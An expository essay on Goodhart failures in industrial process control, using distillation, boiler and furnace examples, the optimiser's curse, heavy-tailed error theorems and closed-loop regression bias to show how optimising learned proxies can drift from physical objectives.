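# When a learned model optimises a stand-in for a physical objective: Goodhart failures in industrial control

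## What does it mean for a learned model to stand in for a physical objective?

Industrial process control is the automatic steering of physical processes such as distillation columns, paper machines and kilns. Engineers call the process under control the plant. A physical objective is a real quantity that the plant's operator cares about, such as product purity, fuel burned per tonne or equipment life. Thermometers, pressure gauges and flowmeters give readings from second to second, but many physical objectives have no such instrument, so plants use proxies. A proxy is a measured or predicted quantity that a controller optimises in place of the physical objective. It often comes from a learned model, a function that engineers fit to data to predict how the process, its cost or its limits respond to conditions and actions.

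A proxy can track the physical objective for years and then diverge from it once someone starts using the proxy to control the process. This is usually called Goodhart's law, a term that comes from central banking.

### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, wrote in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry reposted in 2018, that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is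 placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, credits his paper there with the first reference to the law. Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The better-known wording is from anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper about audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

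Goodhart's claim is about a relation between two quantities and is hedged ("will tend to"), whereas Strathern's drops the second quantity and the hedge, and is about whether the measure still informs anyone. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates Goodhart's version with wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but a government that restricted them to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was not accidental, but it depended on conditions that held when the data were collected.

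Goodhart's wording is more useful for a plant. In economics and in universities, the law is usually explained by people changing their behaviour when someone sets a target. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses the law in that setting, where people can manipulate the data that feed a prediction. A distillation column has no incentives, so such explanations do not apply unless staff manipulate the readings. But a relation in the plant's records held under the way the plant ran at the time, and it may no longer hold once an optimiser changes how the plant runs. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms by which over-optimising a metric goes wrong, some of which need no human adversary.

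### The layers of plant control

Engineers run large plants with layers of controllers, each sending targets to the layer below, rather than with one central program. In *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, Skogestad (2011) grants that a single controller that collects every measurement and computes every move is conceivable for very simple processes, but doubts that anyone will ever apply one to a chemical plant of normal size.

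The bottom layer consists of the instruments and the valves and motors that act on the process. The regulatory loops sit above it. Each loop compares one measurement with its setpoint, or target value, and moves a valve to reduce the error between them. Most loops use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) puts the number of PID loops in the world at about 5 billion.

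The setpoints come from a supervisory layer that coordinates many loops at once. This layer commonly uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several moves ahead using a model of the plant. Above it, real-time optimisation looks for the most profitable operating point. In Skogestad's scheme, the regulatory loops work in seconds, the supervisory layer in minutes and the local optimisation in about an hour, with site-wide optimisation (daily) and scheduling (weekly) at higher levels. Here, "optimiser" means any procedure in these upper layers that searches for the actions or setpoints with the best proxy value. A safety system, separate from all these layers and with its own sensors and valves, shuts equipment down at fixed limits.

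Machine learning can take over parts of this structure. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes learned functions that supply setpoints in place of real-time optimisation, or control laws in place of MPC. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), an AI agent proposes composition setpoints for a simulated distillation column. A rate limiter restricts how fast the setpoints can change, and a conventional control layer then carries them out.

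Under this division of labour, the lower loops hold a bad setpoint just as tightly as a good one, so a mistake in the proxy can pass down the stack without disturbing any loop the operator watches.

### Where a learned proxy enters

The optimisation that an MPC solves makes the entry points easy to see. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, write it roughly as follows:

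minimise ℓ(s₀, a₀) + ℓ(s₁, a₁) + … + ℓ(s_N, a_N), subject to s₍t+1₎ = f(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the plant at step t, a_t is the action, f predicts the next state and ℓ gives the cost of each step. The controller applies the first action, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. A learned proxy can appear in s₀, f or ℓ.

**The starting state, s₀.** Some of the state can't be measured continuously. Kubosawa and colleagues give the examples of composition and viscosity, which require someone to draw a sample and wait for the analysis. A soft sensor estimates such quantities from instruments that read continuously. For example, it can estimate the purity of a column's product from temperatures, pressures and flows. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2023) represents a soft sensor as a function ŷ = f(m), where m holds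 the easy measurements and ŷ estimates the hard one. This f is not the f in the MPC problem.

The function can be simple. Mojto and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of the measurements is often accurate enough, since a plant usually stays within a target operating range where the relationships between variables are nearly linear. A weighted sum is also cheaper to maintain and easier to inspect. *KANS* (2025) uses a more complex model, a graph neural network, for the same job. Both are learned models because their coefficients are fitted to data.

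A model predictive controller (MPC) chooses its actions using a model of the plant's response, f. For a column that separates methanol from water, the model might predict how far and how soon the bottom temperature will rise if the reboiler supplies more heat. Engineers commonly build this model from the plant's recorded operating data. When its predictions differ from what the plant does, a problem called plant-model mismatch, the optimiser picks the best action for the modelled plant, which may not be the best action for the real one.

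In MPC the user defines the cost, ℓ. In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time, the user defines the reward. Skogestad gives the typical economic cost of a chemical plant as J = cost of feed + cost of energy − value of products, which the optimiser minimises subject to constraints (limits on actions or outcomes). J has no term for equipment life. Suppose a furnace yields more product when its tubes run hotter, but hotter tubes wear out sooner. Each extra degree up to the temperature limit then lowers J, because J leaves out the cost of replacing the tubes. The omission is in the formula a person wrote, so it would do the same harm even with a perfect model of the furnace.

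### A proxy that works until the pressure moves

Distillation provides an example with real figures, and its structure is easier to see because it involves no machine learning. A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling point. A reboiler at the bottom boils the liquid, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Between them, the rising vapour meets the falling liquid on a stack of trays. The lighter component gathers towards the top and the heavier one towards the bottom. An operator needs an analyser or a laboratory to measure the composition directly, but a thermometer on one of the trays is far quicker.

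*New, simpler equations calculate pressure-compensated temperatures* (Linsley, 1997) explains that temperature can stand in for composition because of the Gibbs phase rule. Liquid and vapour in equilibrium have F = C − φ + 2 free variables, where C is the number of components and φ the number of phases. A two-component mixture in two phases therefore has two free variables, so at a fixed pressure each temperature corresponds to exactly one composition. With more components the match is looser, but still good enough that engineers have long relied on it.

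In *Practical Process Control Part 14*, King works through the example of a column that separates propane from butane. The specification allows 5% propane in the butane that leaves the bottom. At a pressure of 12 barg (bar above atmospheric), holding the chosen tray at 84.4°C keeps the propane at that limit. If the pressure drops to 11 barg and the temperature setpoint stays the same, the propane content falls to 2.4%. To keep it at 5%, the tray should be at 80.5°C, which is 3.9°C lower.

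Throughout this time, the temperature loop correctly shows that it is on target. But the butane has become purer than the specification requires, and stripping out the extra propane wastes heat. A rise in pressure would have the opposite effect, leaving too much propane in the butane, and the plant might be unable to sell it as on-grade product.

The pressure may also be changed deliberately. King points out that lowering it saves energy or relieves an overloaded reboiler, that raising it relieves the condenser and may allow more feed, and that engineers often let the MPC adjust the pressure for these reasons. The MPC may therefore break the link between temperature and composition that it relies on. This seems a fair physical reading of Goodhart's sentence, since the link held as long as nobody used the pressure to make money.

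The thermometer in this story is accurate and no learned model has failed, but it is easy to construct a soft sensor that fails in the same way. Suppose engineers fit ŷ = a₀ + a₁T + a₂p, where T is the tray temperature and p the pressure, to a year of records in which the column always ran at 12 barg. The term a₂p is then constant, so the fit cannot separate it from a₀. Any value of a₂ matches the records equally well if a₀ shifts to compensate. If the engineers test the sensor on held-out records, it passes, because those come from 12 barg too. When the optimiser then lowers the pressure, the accuracy of the estimate depends on a value of a₂ that the records did not determine.

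The standard remedy is to replace the thermometer reading with a better proxy, the pressure-compensated temperature. For King's column this is roughly T − 3.9 × (p − 12). At 11 barg and 84.4°C it gives 88.3, which is too high, so the loop cuts the heat until the real temperature falls to 80.5°C. The size of the correction varies widely between columns. In Linsley's example, an ethane-removal column, the same liquid boils at 191.7°F at 400 psia and at 195.1°F at 440 psia, a small shift over the whole operating range. King puts the effect as high as 800°C per bar in vacuum columns, so there even a change of a thousandth of a bar matters.

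Even the better proxy has limits. Linsley notes that the correction assumes a base composition as well as a base pressure, and he has seen operators apply a correction meant for liquid streams to gas streams. Compensating for pressure also does not account for every other change. *Distillation Control*, a paper on troubleshooting industrial columns, reports a benzene tower where engineers used a temperature difference to indicate impurities at the bottom. The relation between the two reversed when the energy input rose, so a controller that relied on the old relation would have pushed the impurity the wrong way.

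### Three faults that look alike from the control room

When a proxy looks good and the product or the equipment does not, people tend to say that the model was wrong. That covers at least three different faults, and they need different repairs. Let J*(u) be the true cost to the operator of running at setpoints u, with everything the operator cares about included. Let J(u) be the cost as someone wrote it down, worked out from what the plant really does, and let Ĵ(u) be the model's prediction of J(u). The gap between what the operator gets and what the optimiser works with is

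J*(u) − Ĵ(u) = [J*(u) − J(u)] + [J(u) − Ĵ(u)]

The difference J* − J is what the written objective leaves out. The difference J − Ĵ is prediction error, which depends heavily on whether u lies inside the covered region, the operating conditions for which the model has enough data to be reliable.

Prediction error inside the covered region is ordinary statistical error. Mojto and colleagues used simulated data on pressure-compensated temperature to fit a single linear model to a process with one operating regime and another to a process with two. On fresh data from within the training regions, the error with two regimes was more than twice as large, because one flat surface cannot follow a curved relation at two separate places. Using a separate linear model for each regime reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.032, on a scale where the variable runs from 0 to 1. A routine test against held-back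 records can detect this kind of error, and a more flexible model or more data will usually reduce it.

Testing on held-back records cannot show how the model performs outside the covered region, because those records come from the same conditions as the rest. Kubosawa and colleagues warn that statistical soft sensors can perform very poorly in situations the records do not contain. The soft sensor fitted at 12 barg and used at 11 has this problem. To address it, Kubosawa and colleagues add a simulator built on physical laws. The boundary of the covered region can also be hard to identify. A plant that has run in two regimes may have no data between them, so a setpoint halfway between can lie within every instrument's recorded range even though the plant has never run there.

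Better prediction does not fix an objective that leaves something out. In the furnace example, a more accurate model of tube temperature does not by itself protect the tubes. It may even shorten their life, because engineers who trust the model can run the furnace hotter, with a smaller safety margin (the distance they keep from a limit to allow for prediction error). Fixing the problem requires changing the objective or the constraints.

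Whether a fault lies in the prediction or the objective depends partly on how the goal was written. If the written goal for King's column is 5% propane, with temperature used to estimate it, the trouble at 11 barg is a prediction error. If the written goal is a tray at 84.4°C, the prediction is perfect and the objective omits pressure. A laboratory sample is the quickest way to start telling the two faults apart. If the laboratory result and the soft sensor disagree, the fault is in the prediction, and the next step is to look for similar operating conditions in the records. If they agree and the tubes are still wearing out early, more data for the soft sensor will not help.

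## Why does optimising a proxy lead to the places where it is wrong?

A model's errors do little harm at settings nobody uses. But an optimiser ranks settings by their proxy value, so any setting the model overrates moves up the ranking. The chosen setting is therefore more likely than a random one to be greatly overrated. This can happen even if the model is right on average.

### Four ways for the link to break

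Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four variants. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, which in a plant are the physical objective and its proxy. Higher values of both are better here, so a quantity to be minimised enters with a minus sign.

In the regressional variant, M is G plus random error. Choosing settings with a high M favours those with a high G, but also those whose error happens to be positive.

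In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the relation between M and G. Sometimes the model is too simple for the wider range. A straight line can fit a curve well over a short stretch, where the terms it leaves out are small, but fit badly where those terms are large. In other cases the process itself behaves differently past some boundary, so even a perfect description of the old region does not predict what happens beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples of such a change come from the weather. A gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, and the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

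In the causal variant, the intervention breaks the relation between the proxy and the objective. Someone might use a wind-speed model to decide where to build windmills, then build so many in one area that they alter the wind. In a hypothetical plant, a controller might increase the flow of cooling air near a thermometer, which lowers the reading but leaves the product as hot as before. Another causal failure occurs when a model learns the wrong effect of an action from the plant's own records.

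The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of how a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

The regressional, extremal and causal variants apply even to a plant that has no intentions, and they can occur together. In King's propane-butane column, a soft sensor fitted at 12 barg has no data from 11 barg, so its failure there is extremal. If the MPC lowered the pressure, the failure is also causal.

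### Selecting an estimate also selects its error

The regressional effect is simple enough to derive in full. Suppose an engineer scores 1,000 candidate settings with a model, and for each one

M = G + e

where e is the model's error. Let G and e be independent standard normal variables, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of M is then 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

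If a setting scores M = m, the expected value of G, the real part of the score, is m/2, because G and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way.

The top score depends on how many settings the engineer tries. The statistics paper *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the expected largest of n standard normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for n = 1,000. Multiplying by √2 gives an expected top score of 4.58, but on average the engineer gets only half of that, 2.29. The other 2.29 is the average error at the top-scoring setting, even though the errors average zero over all 1,000 settings.

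The search was still worth doing, because a setting picked at random has an expected G of 0. A perfect model would have found a setting worth 3.24. If the engineer scores a million settings instead, the expected top score rises to 6.88 and the expected G to 3.44. The physical objective keeps improving, but at half the rate of the proxy, so the gap between them grows. On its own, then, this mechanism leads the engineer to expect too much improvement but does not make the physical objective worse.

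Half is the right fraction only when the error varies as much as G does. In general, for independent normal variables with mean zero, the expected G is M multiplied by

σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

where σ_G and σ_e are the two standard deviations. With an error a quarter as variable as G, the fraction is 16/17, and the engineer would hardly notice. An error that is the same at every setting doesn't affect the ranking at all. The derivation also treats the 1,000 errors as independent of each other, which is pessimistic for most plant models. A smooth model that is wrong at 84.4°C will be wrong by nearly the same amount at 84.5°C, so 1,000 closely spaced setpoints contain far fewer than 1,000 separate chances for a lucky error.

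Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper shows that someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest illustration, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

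The forecast for an option can be too optimistic even when that option is the right choice. This problem fades as one option becomes clearly better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. A simulation error had made that paper's figures too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new ones. When the true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first published. At a separation of two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, about four times the figure first published.

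Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. In the example with 1,000 settings, this halves every score, which corrects the forecast but does not change the ranking.

Adjusting the scores can change the ranking when some estimates are less certain than others. As an invented example, suppose G has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. Setting A scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, so its adjusted value is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4. Setting B scores 4 with an error variance of 3, so its adjusted value is 4 × 1/4 = 1. B has the higher raw score, but A ranks first after the adjustment. The adjustment requires the engineer to know how uncertain each estimate is, which is hardest to know outside the covered region.

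### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors do less harm because very large ones almost never occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens when very large errors do occur. They keep the equation in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error, and for most of the paper they assume that the error is independent of the goal. They then select ever smaller fractions of the candidates, those with the highest M, and work out what happens to G.

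When the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of G keeps rising while the correlation falls. If the error varies a tenth as much as the goal, the rough threshold for trouble is about one candidate in 5 × 10²¹.

The result changes when the error has a fatter tail. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, G improves up to a plateau, after which a higher M brings no further benefit. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

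The strong form appears when the error follows a power law, so that the probability density of an error of size x falls only as x^(−β). As the selection gets stricter, the expected G first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up at the value it would have had with no selection. The benefit disappears because G can't exceed 1. A candidate with M = 50 must have an error of at least 49 whatever its G is, so its score provides almost no evidence about G.

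Why would the top scores favour candidates with a lower G, though? A candidate with a low G needs a larger error to reach a given cutoff m. Under a power law, an error that clears a higher bar also clears it by more on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the expected score of a candidate that passes the cutoff, for large m, as

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

where g is its true value. This falls as g rises. Among the candidates that pass, those with the worst true values therefore tend to have the best scores.

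Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that if the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. This is an order-of-magnitude argument, and it doesn't apply to every model with a correlation of 0.9. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the result reverses, and the correlation among the top candidates tends to 1. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, which is fair for the gap between the proxy and the goal, but the harm depends on the tails of the error and the goal.

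When the error is independent of G, selecting for very high M is at worst useless, because the expected G only returns to its ordinary average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem drops the independence assumption. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, yet the expected G falls without limit as M rises, because the error has its heaviest tail where G is worst.

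None of these theorems describes a fitted plant model exactly, because once engineers have fitted the model, its error at a given setting is fixed rather than random. But the last theorem points to a real danger. Operators learn to avoid conditions in which the plant runs badly, so those conditions are often missing from the records. The model may then be least reliable where the outcomes are worst.

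El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a small feedback system, in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the program has shown. The measure underestimates how strongly the tastes drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the goal is 56,539, but the version that scores highest on the measure scores only 986 on the goal. They call this evidence suggestive rather than compelling, but it does show that one wrong parameter in a model of a feedback loop can be enough to make the version that scores best on the measure do badly on the goal.

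Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They think the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. The first claim seems hard to apply to a plant without knowing the tails of the model's errors. The second can be tried on a small physical example.

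### A boiler driven below its records

The boiler here is invented, and so are all its numbers. A boiler takes in more air than its fuel strictly needs, and the percentage of oxygen left in the flue gas, x, shows how much more. Spare air carries heat up the chimney, while too little air leaves fuel unburned. Let the true loss, in arbitrary units, be

L(x) = 0.5x + 20 exp(−2.5x)

The term 0.5x represents heat lost with the excess air, and the exponential term represents unburned fuel. The operators have always kept the oxygen between 3% and 6%. In that range the exponential term is never more than 0.011, so engineers who fit a straight line to the records get approximately 0.5x. The line passes any test on held-out records.

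An optimiser that minimises 0.5x will choose the lowest oxygen it may use. Suppose that is 0.5%.

| Oxygen (%) | Loss predicted by the line | True loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 1.84 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.98 |

At 0.5% oxygen the line predicts a loss of 0.25, but the true loss is 5.98, about four times the true loss at 3%. The true loss is lowest where its derivative, 0.5 − 50 exp(−2.5x), equals zero. This happens at x = ln(100)/2.5, or about 1.84% oxygen, where the loss is 1.12.

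The optimiser was right to go below 3% oxygen, because the true loss keeps falling until 1.84%. The loss then rises, but it is no higher than at 3% until the oxygen drops to about 1.25%, below which it climbs steeply. The predicted loss falls at a steady rate throughout, so the proxy gives no sign of the turning point. Maier and colleagues say the breaking point can't be found in advance, which is true for someone who has only the records from 3% to 6%.

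This is an extremal failure, and the regressional effect contributes almost nothing to it. If a model errs by at most δ at every setting the optimiser may choose, the chosen setting is at most 2δ worse than the best one available, because the model can overrate the chosen setting by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ. Between 3% and 6% oxygen, 2δ is 0.022, so favouring settings that the model overrates can't make the result worse by more than that until the optimiser leaves this range.

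Maier and colleagues use a standard breakdown of the error in a trained model. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model can't represent the truth, estimation error because the data are limited or unrepresentative, and optimisation error because the fitting procedure stops short of the best fit. The straight line fitted to the boiler data has approximation error because it can't curve. A neural network could curve, but the data would barely constrain how. The unburned-fuel term reaches only 0.011 at the edge of the records, so with even a modest scatter of 0.05 in the measured losses, it would take a great many readings to distinguish a curve that turns up sharply below 3% from one that continues straight. Replacing the line with a neural network would mostly exchange approximation error for estimation error.

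The boiler could also enter a different regime. If the flame became unstable below 1% oxygen, even an engineer who knew L(x) exactly would make wrong predictions there, because the formula describes a steady flame.

### What the objective leaves out

Besides the prediction error discussed so far, there can be a gap between the written cost J and the true cost J*. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove conditions under which such a gap is ruinous.

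In their set-up, a person cares about several attributes of the world and has a continuous utility function U that rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. More of one attribute therefore eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

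If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute that the objective omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose one were still above its bound. The machine could lower it a little without reducing the objective, and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the objective does cover. The objective would rise, so the original state wasn't optimal.

An attribute at its lower bound need not be a disaster. The main theorem says when it is, and it has two conditions:

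- For any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and reach that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up with something either infeasible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low lower bound.

If both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to any level, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, without compactness, a machine can fully optimise some incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Compactness holds, for example, when the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as any attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that the resources needed for an extra unit of any attribute stay above some fixed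 positive amount.

Their illustration has four attributes, but the objective covers only two. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and this decline occurs whichever two attributes the objective covers.

The furnace from the previous section fits this set-up fairly well. The attributes are output, which the written cost includes, and remaining tube life, which it omits. The theorem then implies that the optimiser will use up tube life as long as doing so yields any extra product.

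In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in a philosophy journal, Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem implies harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and real bounds may not be. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, where the attributes x and y cannot go below zero and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimiser that counts only x ends near x = 4.25, y = 0, with a utility of about 4.25. Compactness holds wherever the optimiser starts, but this result is a loss from (3, 3), where utility is 6, and a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4.

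The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest value. Surely optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth offers two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound in the best feasible states, so maximising the proxy never reaches the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, which is stronger, some omitted attribute is above its bound today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

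An engineer could check whether Actual Balance holds for a particular plant. It holds for the life of furnace tubes, because no amount of extra output is likely to make up for tubes that have failed. It may not hold for a cheap filter that the plant can replace in an hour, and running that filter until it is exhausted may be profitable. Leaving a quantity out of the objective is dangerous when the plant can raise output by reducing that quantity and the extra output can't make up for the loss.

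These results describe where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it causes harm. In a plant the harm may come quickly, because a real-time optimiser can produce setpoints at a corner of the permitted region in a single calculation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. If the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective to cover the attributes that matter most in the current state, as long as the machine moves slowly between revisions and wastes nothing. Neth objects that both solutions assume someone can measure the omitted attributes, and that if they could, there would be little need for a proxy. This seems too pessimistic about industrial plants, where an engineer may be able to hold the tube temperature below a fixed value even without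 being able to put a price on tube life.

### Does a controller select anything?

One objection is that all this describes selection, while a plant needs control, a distinction drawn in the essay *Selection vs Control*. A selection process evaluates many candidates and keeps the best. A control process acts within a single run, where every action affects the outcome. A thermostat controls without any search, and *Selection vs Control* puts most guided missiles in the same class. On this view, the best-of-1,000 calculation is an odd fit for a feedback loop, which has no list of candidates.

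The objection is largely right for the regulatory loops. A PID loop doesn't compare estimates, so it can't select one that looks best by chance. But King's temperature loop still delivered the wrong composition when the pressure changed. Extremal and causal Goodhart failures can occur whenever a proxy is held on target while conditions change.

The objection is weaker for the layers above. The essay's example of a mixed case is a chess program, which is a control process because it has to play each game well, but which chooses each move by searching through many. An MPC has the same structure. It may use calculus rather than a list to find its plan, but each time it solves the problem it still selects the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so a plan is more likely to be chosen if the model underestimates its cost.

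In control, unlike in selection on paper, testing a setting means running the plant at that setting, which may damage it. A designer who compares candidates in a simulation can discard a bad one without harm. However, running the plant also provides a measurement that the simulation could not.

### Is the proxy the problem, or the maximising?

Another objection is that plants have run on proxies since they first had instruments, mostly without trouble, so proxies as such can't be at fault. Neth largely agrees, despite the paper's title, writing that "using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard." Neth accepts that people need proxies when true value is too complicated to measure, and that optimising one can bring real improvement in the short run, but objects to maximising a fixed proxy without stopping.

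Neth's most practical suggestion for avoiding over-optimisation is to push the proxy until the true outcome starts to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This resembles the early stopping that Karwowski and colleagues propose for reinforcement learning. It doesn't require measuring every attribute, but someone has to know whether the true outcome is improving or getting worse. Neth concedes that this is hard when the effects are delayed or when something else may have caused them.

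The invented boiler is an easy case. Suppose the operators lower the oxygen from 3% in steps of 0.25 and measure the actual loss after each step. It falls from 1.51 to 1.13 by the time they reach 1.75%, then rises to 1.22 at 1.5%. They go back one step and are within 0.01 of the true optimum, even though they used the same bad model that would have led them to 0.5% without these measurements. The furnace is harder because output rises within minutes of each extra degree, but the damage to the tubes may take months to show. If the operators wait for things to get worse before they stop, they will stop too late.

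## Why can a plant's own records teach a model the wrong effect of its actions?

The straight line fitted to the boiler's records failed because they stopped at 3% oxygen. A model can also be wrong about settings that the records cover well. Operators and controllers change pressures and flows in response to what the process is doing, so the records mix the effect of each action with the conditions that prompted it. A relation fitted to those records may not hold if the plant's method of choosing actions changes.

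### Box's frothing reactor

The statistician George Box (1966), in *Use and Abuse of Regression*, separates two uses of a fitted equation. One is to predict an outcome from passive observation, assuming that the causes and correlations behind the data continue undisturbed. The other is to improve the outcome by finding out how deliberate changes to the inputs will affect it.

His example is a hypothetical chemical process that sometimes froths. The operators' standard procedure is to raise the pressure whenever frothing appears, to suppress it. Nobody suspects that an unmeasured impurity causes the frothing and also lowers the yield.

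Here is the example with invented numbers. Clean batches run at a pressure of 10 and yield 80. Impure batches froth, so the operators run them at 12, and they yield 75. Pressure itself has no effect on yield. A regression of yield on pressure gives a slope of (75 − 80)/(12 − 10) = −2.5 points per unit of pressure, and the line

yield = 105 − 2.5 × pressure

passes exactly through every record.

The line is excellent for passive prediction, since a gauge reading of 12 does correspond to a yield of 75. But an optimiser that maximises predicted yield will lower the pressure. If the pressure can go as low as 8, the line predicts a yield of 85. If 30% of batches are impure, the actual average yield stays at 78.5, and the impure batches now froth with nothing to suppress the froth.

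Limiting the optimiser to familiar pressures doesn't help much. The plant has run most of its batches at a pressure of 10, yet if the optimiser holds every batch there, the line predicts 80, the plant delivers 78.5, and the frothing returns. *Quality Quandaries* (1996), a technical report on the same problem, says that a regression on data that didn't come from a designed experiment may predict well and still be "totally misleading" about causes.

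An impurity analyser would not solve this in these records, because the operators always set the pressure to 10 + 2z, where z is 1 for an impure batch and 0 for a clean one. If the engineers fit yield = a + b × pressure + c × z, any coefficients with a + 10b = 80 and 2b + c = −5 fit perfectly. The true values, b = 0 and c = −5, meet the second condition, but so do b = 3 and c = −11, which would make an optimiser raise the pressure instead. As well as the analyser, the engineers need some batches in which the pressure differed for a reason unrelated to the impurity.

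### When the controller supplies the correlation

An automatic controller can do what Box's operators did, and do it continuously. Engineers say that a plant runs in closed loop when its measured output helps determine its inputs, and in open loop when it doesn't. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) retells a distillation example from the control engineer John MacGregor. Reflux is the condensed liquid that a column returns to its top tray, and more of it makes the overhead product purer. In the column's records, though, high reflux went with low purity, because the controller and the operators both raised the reflux whenever purity fell. Someone who ignored the chemistry would wrongly conclude from these records that more reflux lowers purity.

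A simplified loop, with invented numbers to follow, shows where the wrong sign comes from. Let u be the reflux and y the purity, both as deviations from their usual values, averaged over periods long enough for the loop to settle:

y = gu + v

u = r − ky

Here g is the true effect of reflux on purity, v is a disturbance that nobody measures, such as a change in the feed, and k is the strength of the controller's response. The last term, r, is any movement of the reflux that has nothing to do with purity. Let r and v be independent, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_v. Solving the two equations gives y = (gr + v)/(1 + gk) and u = (r − kv)/(1 + gk). With unlimited data, a regression of y on u then gives the slope

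(gσ_r² − kσ_v²) / (σ_r² + k²σ_v²)

If r is always zero, this equals −1/k, which does not depend on the true effect g. The regression has recovered the inverse of the controller's own rule.

Tight control also hides the effect of reflux. As k grows, the controller cancels each disturbance so well that purity barely moves while reflux moves a great deal. The fitted slope, −1/k, approaches zero, so reflux appears to have no effect even though it is what keeps purity steady.

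The table uses g = 2, k = 0.5 and σ_v = 1. Its last column shows how much the purity varies, which the extra movement makes worse.

| σ_r (independent movement of the reflux) | Estimated effect (true value 2) | Standard deviation of purity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 3.04 |

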